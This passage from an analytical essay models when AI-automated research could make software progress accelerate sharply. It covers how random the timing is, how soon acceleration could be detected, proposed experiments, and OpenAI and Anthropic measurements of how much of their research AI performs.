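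This calculation treats the start date and B as independent. They probably aren't, because strong feedback would help AI take over research sooner and also speed up the takeoff that follows. Early starts would then tend to go with fast takeoffs, which would widen the range of dates.

### Chance in the timing of discoveries

Even a forecaster who knew every constant couldn't give an exact date, because discoveries come at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues model this by having improvements arrive at random, at an average rate that rises as software gets better. The next table uses their results to give times in months, with B at exactly 0.39 and the same starting growth rate as before.

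| Each improvement makes software | Mean blow-up time | 5% to 95% range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| twice as good | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| ten times as good | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If each improvement is small, the range of dates is narrow because short and long waits mostly cancel out. If each improvement doubles capability, the wait for the first one accounts for about 42% of the variance. One slow discovery at the start is then enough to cause a long delay, but a very early blow-up requires a series of quick ones.

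Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, and Li and colleagues treat it as a free parameter. Real improvements also vary in size, from small fixes to changes like the transformer. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average blow-up time (measured in units of the current wait between improvements), the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size, so mixed sizes would widen the range.

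When B is known and positive, very long waits are exponentially rare, so the average wait is finite even though the timing is random. The infinite average comes entirely from not knowing B. More research could reduce that uncertainty, but it couldn't remove the randomness.

As the blow-up gets closer, the forecast range narrows in months but not as a percentage of the time left. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. At the start, when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. After four doublings, the expected doubling time is about 1.5 months and the range is 3.3 to 10.8 months. The top of the range is still more than three times the bottom, because after each improvement the remaining process has the same form as the original but runs faster.

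Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In this example, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would be too late in 14% of cases.

### How soon acceleration would be detectable

Li and colleagues also worked out how soon an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. They assumed the easiest case, in which the observer sees every improvement when it happens, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would raise that rate if growth were accelerating. The observer waits for a fixed number of improvements and then decides, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Times are again in months.

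| Each improvement makes software | Improvements needed | Average time of decision | Average time left | Software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 3.6 times better |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 17 times better |
| twice as good | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 512 times better |
| ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 100,000 times better |

With improvements of 1%, the answer becomes clear while the observer still has most of the time left, but with doublings it becomes clear after growth has become more than ten times as fast.

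Weaker feedback is harder to detect. For small improvements, the number of improvements needed is about 3.19 divided by the two-thirds power of B ln(1 + h), where h is the size of each improvement (0.01 for 1%). Lowering B from 0.39 to 0.1 raises the number of 1% improvements needed from 130 to about 320. The decision then comes after about 18 months, though the blow-up also comes much later, at 65 months.

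Real observers would take longer because they don't know the starting rate exactly and can't see individual improvements. Li and colleagues think the first problem would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. The second is hard to solve by counting manuscripts, because some contain ideas that don't work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

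*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise warns that extreme intelligence explosion scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the paper recommends collecting indicators more systematically.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

In the worked example, better information about B would help most. If its standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the 5% to 95% range for the blow-up would be 10 to 45 months, and the chance of no blow-up would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. A 20% error in the starting growth rate moves the median by only three or four months.

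Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from theory and existing statistics. The available data mix together the effects of factors such as better algorithms, better training data and more computing power. Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments that would vary one factor at a time.

The first experiment would measure how much software progress comes from data. A company could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, then compare all four combinations. If better data explained half of the progress in language models, the growth rate due to algorithms would fall from 1.1 to 0.55 a year. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from OpenAI's inputs would then fall from 0.96 to 0.48, provided effort on algorithms grew as fast as research effort overall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most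 software progress might come from better data. An explosion would still be possible if AI could also keep improving the data, so the experiment would need a follow-up to find out who or what had improved it.

Their second proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and count the innovations they produce. This would help measure w, the weight on computing power in research effort. Ho and Whitfill currently estimate w at 59% to 75%, based on company spending. If research effort equals K^w L^(1−w), as in their simplest adjustment, a blow-up with fixed computing power would require r above 2.4 at the lower weight and above 4 at the higher one.

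Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomly varying the number of researchers, which would let us estimate w and lambda separately. But a trial inside one company would probably overstate lambda for the whole field, because a team that doubles in size can pick up ideas nobody else is working on, while a field that doubles in size will duplicate more of its work.

The third experiment would test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, computing power would be less of a constraint. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this, which is that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing this at the frontier takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, so few organizations could do it.

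None of these experiments measures beta directly. A company could measure it by keeping a team's size and computing power fixed for several years and recording how the team's percentage progress changes as software improves. If beta is 1.01, that percentage should roughly halve each time software quality doubles. This would take longer than a one-off trial, but B cannot be calculated without an estimate of beta, even if lambda is known exactly.

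*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about experiments. It argues that AI probably won't be able to do every part of AI research in the next year or two, so its contribution will run into diminishing returns, even if a later, more capable system's would not. This is a good objection to extrapolating from measurements of today's AI agents. It is a weaker objection to experiments on computing budgets or data, which don't require AI to do the research.

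### OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements

The companies' own figures mostly describe research inputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. To turn this into a speed-up, a forecaster has to know how much an agent-workday is worth relative to a human one. If they are worth the same, total labor is 4.1 times human labor alone. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth as much, total labor is 1.3 times human labor alone. Progress might rise in proportion to labor, or only as its cube root if computing power has two thirds of the weight and lambda is 1. The same measurement is therefore compatible with progress anywhere from 1.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

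OpenAI's other results suggest that some work still depends on people. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

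In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to OpenAI's Astra-class models by 59% in a week, and about 85% of what was cut went to other models. This shows how quickly the company can move computing power between projects. If OpenAI also published how much research progress slowed during such interruptions, forecasters could use that data to estimate w.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much AI research its model Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records. One Claude model studied how people and AI did them, and another rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August. More than 90% of the work was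 rated at least collaborative, and none was rated fully autonomous.

The index is more useful for estimating when takeoff starts than how fast it goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from collaborative work, and the index doesn't measure how much faster that has become. The index also reaches its maximum when AI does everything by itself, which is when the full-automation equation begins to apply, so the index can't measure B after that. Using Claude models as raters could also introduce error, though a constant error would affect the index's trend less than its level.

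Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that each researcher is about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. The estimate assumes that staff used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding.

That result barely depends on how well code can replace other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in output means AI has made coding extremely fast; if it is a good one, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. Allowing for AI helping less with important code lowers it to between 2.3 and 2.7, and allowing for wordier code could lower it to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5.

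Records of how researchers spend their time would narrow this further. If they spend 17% of their time coding instead of half, code is a poor replacement for other work, but if they spend 83%, it is a good one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking time use and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, which bears on w. Companies could collect both without running an experiment.

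Productivity per researcher differs from the speed of progress, and estimates of the conversion between them vary widely. Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa uses, researchers have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the speed of overall AI progress takes about a fivefold increase in productivity. It disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies a factor of around 40. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since overall progress also includes gains from larger training runs.

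If all three factors described the same thing, progress would rise as research labor to the power 0.55, 0.43 or 0.19. With computing power fixed, this power takes the place of lambda in B = lambda − beta. The disagreement could therefore move B by 0.36, more than the standard deviation in the worked example. With beta near 1, none of the three would allow a blow-up. (They also describe researchers who work faster, and extra copies working in parallel would probably help less.)

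Growth in computing power also complicates METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power for experiments when they become more productive, and that counting this growth separately lowers AI's share to less than half. If the share were half, AI's part of a 1.9-fold speed-up would be about 1.45-fold. This lower figure is the relevant one for a blow-up on a fixed stock of chips.

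Publishing a single number can also hide how uncertain a company is. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A range would have shown readers that Anthropic couldn't be sure whether the factor was above or below 2.

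### Evidence against a blow-up

The strongest evidence available before full automation would come from giving research teams twice the labor but no extra computing power. If research effort equals K^w L^(1−w) and beta is about 1, a blow-up with a fixed stock of chips requires the teams' progress to more than double. A gain of only 50% would be strong evidence against such a blow-up, but it wouldn't rule out a slower explosion in which AI also expands the supply of chips.

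If AI came to lead most research tasks and progress didn't speed up, that would also count against a blow-up. This evidence would arrive late, because faster progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities (METR, 2026). Generation time, the time from one improved system to the next, is also worth watching. Ord's argument suggests that if it stopped falling, growth could continue but could not blow up.

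Once AI does all the research, the growth rate becomes the best evidence about B. With B at 0.39 and the starting rate from the worked example, software should be improving 3.6 times as fast after a year as at the start. If the measured ratio is instead 1, and could be wrong by 20% either way, B would lie between −0.14 and 0.09, and any blow-up would come at least six years after full automation.

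Not having reached the blow-up yet is much weaker evidence. In the worked example, the chance that growth never blows up starts at 10%. If a forecaster knows only that no blow-up has happened yet, that chance rises to 14% after one year, 28% after two and 56% after five.

No finite amount of data can show that B is exactly zero rather than slightly above it, but data can rule out a blow-up before a given date. At the starting growth rate used here, for example, showing that B is below 0.054 would rule out a blow-up for ten years.
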